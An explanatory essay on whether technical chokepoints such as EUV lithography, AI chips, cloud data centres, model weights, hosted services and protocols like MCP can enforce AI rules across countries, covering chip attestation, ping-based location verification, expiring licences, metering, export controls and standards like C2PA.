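# Whether technical chokepoints can enforce AI rules across countries and cultures

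## What a technical chokepoint is, and where AI has them

A technical chokepoint is a component, service or protocol that many users need and few parties control, so whoever controls it can set conditions on its use. A protocol is an agreed set of rules for exchanging data between systems. Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on several chokepoints. For example, one Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

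Chokepoints interest people who write rules for AI because the technology crosses borders more easily than law does. A government can make and enforce law only within its jurisdiction, which covers a certain territory and certain persons. A company may develop an AI model in one country, run it in another and sell access in dozens more, where people have different laws and different ideas of what a machine should refuse to do. Some researchers and officials hope to enforce rules on AI through advanced chips, others through shared protocols and standards. Their opponents include people who think that territorial governments do the real enforcing however the technology is designed, and people who want to keep contested values out of shared infrastructure altogether.

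How well a chokepoint can enforce a rule depends largely on the rule. Suppose one rule requires anyone who trains a model using more than a set amount of compute to notify a regulator, and another bans AI systems from producing insulting content about religion. During training, developers run vast amounts of data through a model and adjust it step by step. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model, counted in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

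Governments have adopted rules much like the notice rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recounts that the EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023, which a later order revoked in January 2025, required reports from developers above a compute threshold and from companies that rent out very large clusters of chips. The order set the cluster threshold at 10²⁰ operations a second, together with a minimum networking speed. A cluster running at that rate would reach the European threshold in about 28 hours. Real training runs take longer because no cluster keeps every chip fully busy.

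### Coordinating, detecting and preventing

The media scholar Nicole Starosielski describes a chokepoint as a narrow corridor where someone could stop movement with very little effort (*Strangling the Internet*, Limn). Chokepoints also have other uses, which are easy to confuse with stopping movement.

A shared technical point can serve only to help willing parties coordinate. The Radio Regulations, a treaty among the members of the International Telecommunication Union, set out how countries coordinate their radio communications. They bind states but not telecommunication companies directly, so they depend on states' consent and on national laws that carry them out, as E-International Relations explains. A common form for reporting large training runs would work in much the same way, saving honest developers trouble but doing nothing about a developer who didn't report.

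Detection and prevention are ways to enforce rules on actors who won't follow them willingly. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) introduced the usual international relations terms for both. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). SWIFT, the network that carries messages between banks, has been used for both. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States used SWIFT data to find organisations that funded terrorist groups, and in 2012 the United States and Europe pressured SWIFT into cutting off Iranian banks, as Lawfare recounts.

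Enforcing a rule here means making it hold against someone who would rather break it, either by preventing the breach or by detecting and penalizing it. The existing compute thresholds are weak by that standard. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. A developer who understates the figure therefore risks being caught only through a leak or an investigation.

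### From chipmaking machines to end users

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for intervening at compute. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw a great deal of power. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. They can be counted and their speed measured, and several steps of their supply chain have very few suppliers. Data, algorithms and finished models lack most of these properties, so they are much harder to use as chokepoints.

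The bottom layer is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In *Our products*, the Dutch company ASML says its EUV technology is unique to it, and Sastry and colleagues also identify ASML as the only maker. Producers of both advanced processors and memory chips use the machines, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. The company sold 535 systems of all kinds that year, few enough for a government to license each sale individually.

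China is trying to build its own lithography machines. A state-owned company in Shanghai has begun to mass-produce the older generation, deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. It reportedly plans to make about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. The machines need further testing and remain well behind ASML's, but a chipmaker can use DUV machines to make finer circuits by exposing the same layer several times, though this is less efficient. China is much further from producing EUV machines. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that the startup Langdao Silex has shown a prototype EUV light source and promises a commercial product in three to five years. The light source is only one component of an EUV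 machine, and its reported performance falls far short of commercial needs. The experts in Jo's article doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, the materials scientist Ahn Jin-ho, says he has yet to hear of mass production on a DUV-type machine that China announced several years ago. The equipment chokepoint therefore looks secure for EUV but is starting to loosen for older machines.

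A few companies design most AI chips, and even fewer manufacture the most advanced ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the world's stock of AI chips, attributes the large majority of AI computing capacity to the chips of five companies: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. Sastry and colleagues gave Nvidia over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, but that market excludes the chips Google designs for itself. Epoch AI found that those chips gave Google more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. In 2020 TSMC of Taiwan had about 90% of contract manufacturing for chips at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues wrote that TSMC still made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. A chip seller knows how many chips it ships and to whom. To learn more, it would need hardware-enabled mechanisms,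 which are functions in or on a chip that report on its use or limit it.

Most advanced chips end up in data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share was falling. OpenAI and Anthropic obtained almost all of their compute from cloud providers, which rent out computing power. Epoch AI names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. It warns that many of the underlying chip counts are significantly uncertain because most companies do not disclose their sales.

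Chip ownership is also a poor measure of who uses the chips. A company can rent chips in another country, so a 5% share of the chips does not mean a 5% share of the computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A regulator who watched only those developers would probably miss most of the world's AI chips, while watching every data centre would take in a great deal of computing that rules on frontier models don't cover.

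Cloud providers already keep billing records of the work done in their data centres, showing the type of chip, the hours used, the networking between chips and the power draw. A provider could also check who its customers are. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, proposed in an interview with the United States Studies Centre that providers should screen their customers' computing processes as well. Ansari points out that one provider's records do not cover companies that run their own chips, and that a customer can split a job among several providers so that no single one sees a large run.

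Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, stored as files. This chokepoint can disappear quickly because any number of people can hold the same file, whereas two people cannot use a chip's full capacity at once. Many developers keep their weights secret, but others publish them, and anyone can then download and run these open-weight models. Sastry and colleagues compare the general problem of controlling information that is easy to copy to the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Secret weights can also leak through hacking or an insider. Running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, compared with the tens of thousands used to train a leading model, so whoever obtains the file doesn't need a giant data centre.

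While a developer keeps its model's weights private, customers can use the model only through a host, by sending requests over a network and receiving answers. The host controls the accounts and can read, filter or block requests and answers. Serving a popular model takes thousands of chips, which limits the number of possible hosts, but a customer refused by one host may turn to another or to an open-weight model. The layer above hosted services consists of protocols for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by calling on other software. A protocol's maintainers control its specification but usually not the programs other people write to follow it. Users are the top layer, and they are too numerous and scattered to form a chokepoint.

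The layers differ in what their controllers could notice about the two rules:

| Layer | What the controller can observe | A large training run without notice | An insult to a religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Orders and deliveries of machines | No | No |
| Chips | Quantities and buyers | Only that a buyer has the means | No |
| Data centres | Customers, chip-hours, power, networking | Often, unless the customer splits the job | Not from billing records |
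| Model weights | Who holds the file, until it spreads | No, since training is already over | No |
| Hosted services | Requests and answers | Only the host's own runs | Yes, if the host can judge what is insulting |
| Agent protocols | Whatever the messages declare, for those who relay them | Only if someone declares it | Only if someone reads the content |
| End users | Their own exchanges | No | Yes, one exchange at a time |

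### The matching layers of the internet

The internet has a similar stack with a longer record, and its physical base is the undersea cable network. Starosielski shows that cable chokepoints have several causes. Some are geographic. Sunil Tagare, the head of a cable company, estimated in 2017 that a failure in Egypt would take down at least a third of the global internet. Others exist because a single carrier owns every route in and out of a country. Regulation can also create them. In 2011, Indonesia required that only Indonesian ships with Indonesian crews repair cables in its waters, when no such ship existed. Like chips, cables are a blunt chokepoint, because cutting one stops both lawful and unlawful traffic.

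Five regional registries assign the numerical addresses that computers use to find each other. The domain name system, a hierarchy with a single root, translates readable names into those addresses. Certificate authorities vouch cryptographically that a website belongs to the name it displays, and browser makers choose which authorities to trust. Control over any of these systems can make a site hard to reach, but none of them involves reading the site's content.

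Platforms handle content, as hosted AI services do. Bannerman (2019), in a review of Tusikov's book *Chokepoints*, names Google, eBay, GoDaddy and PayPal as intermediaries that control huge parts of search, online marketplaces, domain names and payments. Tusikov studied what such firms did after mass protests in January 2012 against the Stop Online Piracy Act, a US copyright bill. The bill failed, but a small group of corporations then carried out much of it through private agreements, with tacit backing from the US and other governments. Her case shows that a platform can enforce a rule about content without a statute, and that the public may have little say in choosing the rule.

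### Four conditions for enforcement

A chokepoint can make a rule hold against an unwilling party in another country only if four conditions are met together:

1. The target cannot easily go around the point.
2. The point reveals the conduct that the rule is about.
3. The controller can act on what it sees.
4. Other states and users tolerate the control.

A chokepoint can be hard to avoid for different reasons. Only ASML can yet build EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Farrell and Newman explain that hubs like SWIFT persist because each user gains from being where the others are, so a challenger has to offer a better service and also persuade many users to move at once. An engineering lead lasts until a rival catches up, but a hub can lose its position quickly if enough users agree to leave together. Neither an engineering lead nor a network of users makes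 a published weights file hard to avoid.

The notice rule and the insult rule differ most in whether a chokepoint reveals the conduct. A huge training run leaves physical traces, so a data-centre operator may notice it without reading any of the data. The operator can't detect an insult this way, because the same chips use the same power to produce a respectful essay or a blasphemous one. Even a host who reads both essays has to decide whose idea of blasphemy to apply.

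A controller who detects a breach also needs the authority to respond. According to Farrell and Newman, a state must have jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use the hub. They found that the United States could make internet companies hand over information but lacked the institutions to demand that other states be cut off from the network. With SWIFT, it could obtain information and have states cut off, as long as its allies agreed. The AI supply chain also runs through several jurisdictions, with Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, and American designers and cloud providers, so a rule that uses the whole chain needs several governments to cooperate.

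Toleration is the hardest condition to measure, because people often withdraw it slowly. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 and applied many of them to foreign firms, France's finance minister objected that the United States was not the world's "economic policeman", but the sanctions still had force. Other states can respond by building a substitute. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables, and Germany tried to develop wireless communication to escape that dominance. China's lithography programme has a similar purpose. A control that works this year can therefore encourage states to develop substitutes that later weaken it, and how soon that happens depends partly on how many governments regard the rule behind the control as fair.

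## The case for enforcing rules through chips

The most detailed proposals for enforcing AI rules across borders attach the rules to the chips themselves. They rely on Sastry and colleagues' finding that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that a handful of companies control its supply.

Those properties matter because anyone building one of the most capable models needs thousands of advanced chips. A government with influence over the chip suppliers can therefore learn who is in a position to build one, and can set conditions before anyone does.

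Sastry and colleagues sort the possible conditions by purpose. Some would improve visibility, such as an international registry of chips. Others would change the allocation of compute, for instance by steering it towards beneficial projects or other countries. The rest are for enforcement and include a cap on how many chips a buyer can link together, remote control over chips already sold, and a requirement that several parties give cryptographic approval before a large training run starts. The authors disagree among themselves about which of these policies, if any, would be desirable.

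Today's export controls act mainly at the moment of sale. In Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025), Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains why this is a weakness. Other companies usually build Nvidia's chips into servers and sell them to the final customer, and a server company may sell to a buyer that looks legitimate but is really in China. A hardware-enabled mechanism would extend the control past the sale. For example, a chip that needed a new licence every month would still need one in Shenzhen, even if the seller's government had no inspectors there.

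Several researchers have since turned the argument into specific proposals. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a regulator could check where a chip is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) covers location reports and limits on linking chips. James Petrie has designed off-switches for chips, and Haydn Belfield, one of Sastry's co-authors, has proposed a treaty on advanced chips modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, complains that much of the policy literature invokes "hardware kill switches" and "on-chip metering" without asking whether anyone can build them. The complaint is fair, because some of these mechanisms need little more than a software update, while others have never even been prototyped.

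### How a chip proves what it is

Most of the designs start with attestation, a cryptographic proof of which chip is answering and what software it runs. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, already has the necessary parts. The process goes roughly like this:

1. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip at the factory.
2. Each time the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the low-level software that runs it, carries a valid signature.
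3. Someone who wants to verify the chip sends it a random number.
4. The chip uses its key to sign the number together with a report on its software, and sends the result back.
5. The verifier checks the signature against a matching public key.

The random number prevents the owner from recording a good answer and replaying it later.

Nvidia built these features so that cloud customers could trust machines they share with strangers, not to secure a chip against its own owner. Ansari cites a RAND report warning that they don't protect the processor from physical attack. Attestation also reveals less than a regulator would like to know, because a valid signature on the firmware doesn't show whether the chip is training a huge model or simulating the climate. Lennart Heim and colleagues, in earlier work that Ansari cites, concluded that nobody could yet verify a customer's workload in detail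 without looking at the customer's code or data. Ansari adds that attestation on these chips did not yet cover jobs that run across many chips, as all frontier training does.

### How a chip proves where it is

Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate chips. Data centres tend to block the signals, and IAPS cites researchers who faked them with equipment that cost about $200. Timing a chip's replies is more promising. As Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a regulator can set up trusted "landmark" servers at known places, which send challenges to a chip and time its signed replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Engineers have already demonstrated the method on H100 chips.

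A signal covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms) in optical fibre, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a challenge and receives the signed reply 5 ms later. The signal had to go out and back, so it spent at most 2.5 ms in each direction, and the chip can be no more than 500 km away:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 km from Singapore, couldn't pass this check. Even over a perfectly straight cable, the signal would take at least 19 ms each way, or 38 ms in all. But the Chinese island of Hainan is only about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a regulator who wanted to rule it out too would have to treat any reply slower than 20 ms as inconclusive.

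A radio or laser link can carry a signal faster than fibre can, at close to 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum. Nothing can travel faster than that, so a cautious regulator would use the vacuum speed, which increases every calculated distance by half.

| | Signal in fibre (200 km/ms) | Signal in a vacuum (300 km/ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest a chip can be if it replies within 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
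| Fastest possible reply from Hainan to Singapore | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Fastest possible reply from Shanghai to Singapore | 38 ms | 25 ms |

In Singapore the stricter figure does little harm, because a circle of 750 km still falls well short of Hainan. It would cause trouble in Japan. IAPS used real network measurements to work through the case of a chip in Tokyo and a server in Osaka. The signal takes 4.665 ms one way. If the signal travels by fibre, the chip is within 933 km of Osaka, and so almost certainly outside China. The stricter figure, the speed of light in a vacuum, allows about 1,400 km, just enough to reach Shanghai, so the owner can no longer prove that the chip is in Japan. IAPS expects the stricter speed to fail chips often even when their owners report the location truthfully, perhaps more than half the time. A server in Tokyo would fix this case. IAPS thinks several dozen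 servers would cover the world, with most of the effort going into the regions close to China and Russia, and that the whole system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

The method is better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at showing that it has been smuggled. If the owner resells the Tokyo chip to a company in Shanghai, the one-way time to Osaka rises to 24.24 ms, which means the chip could be up to 4,848 km away. It might be in China, or still in Japan on a badly connected network. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is around nine times as far away. A slow reply is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the chip has left Japan.

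An owner can make a chip seem farther from a server than it is by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer, because no signal travels faster than light. The method is therefore more reliable for checking whether a chip is outside China than for pinpointing it. To find the exact location, a regulator has to combine the distances from several servers, and an owner can shift the result by delaying some replies more than others.

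The simplest way for a smuggler to evade a location check is to disconnect the chip so that it sends no reply. A regulator can treat a missing reply as suspicious only if it knows which chips should reply, so the method needs a registry of chips and a rule that their owners must report. A bill that the US House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would require location verification for advanced AI chips, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). By contrast, the software described in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* is optional for customers.

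Location verification also depends on each chip's key staying secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by hardware fingerprints instead, which are measurable differences between individual chips. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in what they call small-scale tests. A regulator would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, in different data centres and as they age, so the result shows little more than that the idea deserves a larger trial.

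Another option is to check whether chips are still together. An industry source in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly confirm they can reach their neighbours. A smuggler would have to move the whole group at once to avoid setting off an alarm, though the check doesn't reveal where the systems are.

### Pings compared with inspections

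The main alternative to timing replies is physical inspection. In *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from CSET, the Georgetown centre where Feldgoise works, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen found that ping-based checks and physical inspections were the two best ways to verify a chip's location. CSET then compared the two in a separate cost-benefit analysis and found pings more cost-effective. It concluded that the most effective system would probably rely mostly on pings, with a small number of inspections.

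The scale of smuggling helps explain this result. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Every inspection costs money because someone has to travel to the site, get in and count the chips. A network of servers costs money to set up, but each ping after that is almost free. The cost advantage of pinging would shrink if most exported chips sat in a few very large data centres, since one visit could then cover many of them.

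It would also shrink if pings raised too many false alarms. IAPS's estimate of less than $1 million covers setting up and running the checks, but a regulator would also need staff to follow up on every chip that failed one. If half the compliant chips failed, the follow-up could easily cost more than the servers.

Inspections can fail too. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute, describes companies that send the real chips elsewhere and show inspectors non-functional replica servers. A signed reply is a good defence against this trick, because a replica has no key to sign with. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes remote video inspections, in which an auditor directs someone around the site with a camera. These are cheaper than a visit, but a dishonest owner can stage them or even generate the video with AI. IAPS suggests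 checking with pings first, then sending a person or asking for video if something looks wrong. Pings don't help much while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip must be running to reply.

### Licences, meters and limits on linking chips

An expiring licence is supposed to make a smuggled chip nearly useless, whereas a location check leaves it working. Ansari describes a version from RAND called offline licensing. The licensing authority signs a licence for a particular chip and a set amount of use. The owner can load it as a file, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. The chip checks the signature and counts down the remaining allowance as it works. If the allowance runs out before a new licence arrives, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance, so 1,000 expired chips would have the computing power of ten licensed ones. Part of the idea has a commercial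 precedent, since Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

The hard part is stopping the owner from removing the lock. Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry the chip needs. Every block produces its own random numbers, so an old licence can't be reused. One block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 would take 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects this estimate is too small. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have learned that protection against skilled attackers takes extra space and power, and Petrie's figure seems to allow little for this.

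Metering uses similar hardware to count the arithmetic that a chip performs. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and power, and adapting them would be the cheapest approach. But Nvidia meant them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner because firmware can access them. Petrie and colleagues have proposed a sturdier option, in which a second "guarantee processor" is sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. It would monitor all instructions and data going in and out, keep the count, and erase its secrets if anyone broke into the case. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip down.

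A count from one chip is of little use by itself. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach 10²⁵, the European threshold for extra duties, but 10,000 such chips running at full speed would need less than two weeks. Someone therefore has to work out which chips trained the same model and add up their counts without counting any work twice.

Limits on linking chips would avoid some of this bookkeeping. Developers train a large model by spreading the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections make the job impractical. In a RAND design called Fixed Set, a chip communicates at full speed only with an approved group of other chips. When the US Commerce Department asked for public comment, it raised the idea of holding all other traffic below 1 gigabyte a second. A university could still buy a few dozen chips and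 use them normally, but a smuggler couldn't combine hundreds of small purchases into one big cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that the same functions could also help protect developers' model weights from theft.

New training methods are weakening the case for these limits. Ansari cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) across several continents over ordinary internet connections, and research that cut the bandwidth needed for large-scale training by a factor of a hundred. Leading models have far more parameters, so it remains unclear whether these methods could train frontier models. Nobody has published a figure for a limit that would stop frontier training without hurting climate modellers and other scientists who need large clusters.

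### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari places these designs in a wider taxonomy of 20 mechanisms, of which seven monitor chips, six verify claims about them and seven enforce rules. Each has a readiness rating, from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". The ratings for the mechanisms described above, with the main obstacle to each, are as follows:

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main obstacle |
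|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Near-term with existing commercial hardware; requires R&D to resist determined attackers | Owners have physical access to the chip |
| Location verification | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware | False alarms, and owners who find ways to fake a location |
| Metering | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
| Expiring licences and off-switches | Requires R&D | Designers have to build them into new chips |
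| Limits on linking chips | Speculative on the chip; near-term for outside limits on cluster size | Training methods that need less bandwidth |

The mechanisms governments can use now are mostly administrative, such as cloud billing records, power measurements, customs data and export controls. They work well for a government regulating companies on its own territory. Rival states that signed a treaty would want evidence that didn't depend on trusting each other, but the tools that could provide it are the least mature. Ansari names on-chip metering, cryptographic records of how a developer trained a model, sealed guarantee processors and hardware off-switches, all of which still require R&D. But Ansari also counts physical inspections and controls on chipmaking equipment among the core tools for a treaty, and governments could use both today.

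These ratings are one person's reading of the published literature, and Ansari acknowledges that secret work by chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further along. But a separate review by Barnett and colleagues, which Ansari cites, supports the low rating for metering. It also found that on-chip mechanisms were far from ready and had no working prototypes.

Timing makes the gap more serious. Ansari relies on an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to matter. If chip companies started in late 2026, that would happen between 2032 and 2034. Ansari thinks the concentration of chipmaking, which lets a few governments demand such features, could weaken by about 2032 or last until about 2036. Experts who doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within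 a decade would presumably lean towards the later date. The earlier date also takes into account training methods that no longer need a single large cluster, which could weaken chip controls even if ASML kept its monopoly.

### Whether imperfect detection is good enough

Some of the strongest warnings about these mechanisms come from people who helped make the case for them. Heim, a lead author of the 2024 paper on compute, wrote a separate piece with Markus Anderljung and Belfield that Ansari quotes. In it, they warn that intrusive measures "risk infringing on civil liberties" and that central control over compute could strengthen those who already have power. They also point out that chips with built-in networking limits don't exist yet. The 2024 paper calls remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative".

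Sastry and colleagues also describe how chip controls could fail even if the hardware worked perfectly. Algorithms improve, so developers can reach a given capability with less compute each year. A small, specialised model may be dangerous without needing a large cluster. Strict controls also give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or develop their own. Sastry and colleagues would therefore exempt small-scale computing, use chip controls only against risks that justify acting in advance, and review the controls regularly.

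Supporters of location checks reply that the checks don't have to be perfect to be useful. IAPS compares them to a spam filter, which stops most junk mail even though careful senders can get past it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that an early warning lets officials act faster and raises the risk of getting caught. Adding the checks could also be cheap, because Nvidia's chips already have the hardware and might need only a firmware update. Feldgoise told Marketplace that tracking could deter smugglers.

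Even weak checks can expose large-scale smuggling, because anyone who wants a cluster of thousands of chips has to take the risk many times. Suppose a smuggler moves chips in 20 batches, and each batch has a 10% chance of giving the operation away. If those chances are independent, the probability that all 20 batches get through is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. But the chances may not be independent. A smuggler who finds one reliable way to fake a location can use it on every batch, which reduces the 20 risks to one. Random inspections help here because a trick that gets past the servers won't necessarily fool an inspector in the building.

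Deterrence also depends on who is cheating. IAPS distinguishes companies that badly want to avoid getting caught, such as large American technology firms, from shell companies that will pay to cheat but still want to stay hidden, and from states that don't mind being caught. A basic check is probably enough for the American firms. The shell companies would struggle to always keep their false locations plausible, particularly if a registry recorded where each chip should be. A hostile state has no penalty to fear from a foreign regulator, so a check can only make cheating more expensive. The state would have to build and maintain the means of deception, and it might still lose its suppliers if a mistake exposed them.

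Expiring licences would still slow an owner's chips even if the owner didn't care about getting caught. A state with a good laboratory could probably defeat the lock on a single chip, but Ansari argues that defeating thousands one at a time would be too expensive even for a state, and that the realistic aim is for tampering to leave traces that an inspector can find later. The greater danger is that a state secretly plants a weakness during design or manufacture, because a single change at that stage would affect every chip in the production run.

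## The case for writing rules into protocols and standards

Chip controls reveal little about what people use an AI system for. Protocols govern the messages that AI systems exchange with people, websites and other software, so they are closer to the conduct that many rules address. Some researchers and officials therefore want to write rules into protocols and technical standards. A technical standard is a published specification that companies can follow when they build products and inspectors can use to check those products.

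The idea is older than modern AI. In *Lex Informatica*, Reidenberg (1997) argued that technical capabilities and design choices, as well as governments, impose rules on everyone who takes part in a network. The title echoes *lex mercatoria*, the customary law medieval merchants used in cross-border trade. Reidenberg, a law professor, wanted policymakers to recognise and encourage these technical rules. Kaminski (2023) points out that he considered law inevitable on the internet, while much early writing described it as a frontier.

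Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, made the idea famous. Grimmelmann (2005) calls Reidenberg's article the most important precursor of Lessig's version. *The Laws of Cyberspace* (Lessig, 1998) lists social norms, prices and "architecture" alongside law as constraints on behaviour. A speed bump is architecture in this sense, since it slows even a driver who ignores the speed limit. On the internet, the architecture is software and hardware. *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* gives the example of TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that carry data across the internet. TCP/IP moves data without identifying the sender or the kind of content, which makes it hard for a government to control who says what.

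Lessig stressed that people could change how the internet works by adding layers on top of TCP/IP that identify users or rate content, and companies were already building such layers. He meant this largely as a warning, because if governments stayed out, private programmers would choose which values the new layers protected. People who want to put AI rules into protocols draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same argument, which is that if somebody has to make these choices anyway, the public can take part.

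### Why a protocol can cross borders

Unlike a treaty, a protocol doesn't need governments to adopt it. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) explains that protocols spread through network effects. Nobody has to order newcomers to join, and anyone who leaves loses their connection to the remaining users. Network effects also keep banks on SWIFT.

TCP/IP beat a rival that had much more official support. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and a predecessor of the International Telecommunication Union's standards arm developed a competing design called OSI, which had the backing of the European Community, national telephone administrations and companies such as IBM. But universities were already using TCP/IP, and by the early 1990s many of the committees writing the OSI standards were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP. Even governments that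 object to much of what crosses the internet have kept the protocol. China, for example, filters its traffic heavily but still runs its networks on TCP/IP.

A rule written into the Model Context Protocol (MCP) could reach AI agents in a similar way. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 to give agents a common format for using outside tools, such as a calendar or a company database. Before that, each pairing of agent and tool might need its own connection. OpenAI adopted the protocol four months later. Developers now download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). If the protocol's maintainers added a rule, developers in many countries would encounter it when they next updated their software.

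Developers wouldn't have to follow a rule written into a protocol, because the protocol's maintainers don't control other people's programs. The rule is therefore enforced only when the party at the other end of the connection notices a deviation and objects.

Bucknall and colleagues also give a reason to write rules in early. The internet's first designers gave security a low priority, and every later improvement had to compete with an insecure version that everyone already used. In 2000 the IETF, the main internet standards body, published the specification for HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol. Half of the most popular websites still didn't use it by default in 2017. MCP already has tens of thousands of servers (the programs that offer tools to agents), so a change that breaks them becomes harder to make every month.

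### Four ways a standard can carry a rule

The most direct way to enforce a protocol rule is to refuse to connect to anything that doesn't comply. The operators of ARPANET, the US military network from which the internet grew, did this on 1 January 1983, when they permanently disabled the old protocol and cut off any computer that hadn't moved to TCP/IP. But ARPANET was under a single authority. On today's internet, thousands of independent companies would have to refuse, and whoever refused first would lose customers to the others.

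Certificates let a trusted body check a fact once on behalf of everyone, as certificate authorities do for website names. A certificate covers only the fact the authority checked, so a fraudster can get a valid one for a fraudulent site. A certificate can also reveal more than it needs to. Lessig contrasts one that shows only that its holder is an adult with "one-card-shows-all", which also reveals the holder's name, address and citizenship.

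Defaults work because most people never change them. HTTPS spread partly because browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites and a service called Let's Encrypt made certificates cheaper and simpler to get. Bucknall and colleagues suggest the same approach for agents, where official MCP software would alert users before their agent connects to an unverified server.

A bad default spreads just as easily. In April 2026, OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits pass a command from a configuration file straight to the operating system without checking it. Every server built on the kits inherited this behaviour. One proposed fix would have allowed only verified servers to start, but it would have broken the way every existing local server launches. Anthropic replied that MCP is designed for trustworthy configurations, so each application's developers are responsible for safeguards.

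Legal backing is the fourth way. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. The European Union has a subtler method, which it has used for decades on products such as toys and machinery:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, usually CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard that covers certain legal requirements.
2. Experts, many of them from companies, draft it, and national standards bodies comment and vote.
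3. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard.
4. The law presumes that a product built to the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers.

The EU AI Act extends this presumption to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A supplier can ignore the standard if it shows in some other way that its product complies. Most suppliers would rather follow the standard, including those in Seoul or São Paulo that want to sell in Europe. Other countries can write the same standard into their own laws. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) counts this as one form of "regulatory interoperability". A company could then satisfy several governments with one design, even if none of them had signed a treaty.

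### Labels, watermarks and limits on crawling

Several standards for AI already use these methods. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a specification for signed records of where images, videos and other files came from. The camera, editing program or AI system that produces a file attaches a record called a manifest, which might show that an AI model generated the image or that someone later cropped it. The manifest also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and the producer signs the record with a certified key. A viewer's software can detect changes to the file or the record by recalculating the hash and checking the signature.

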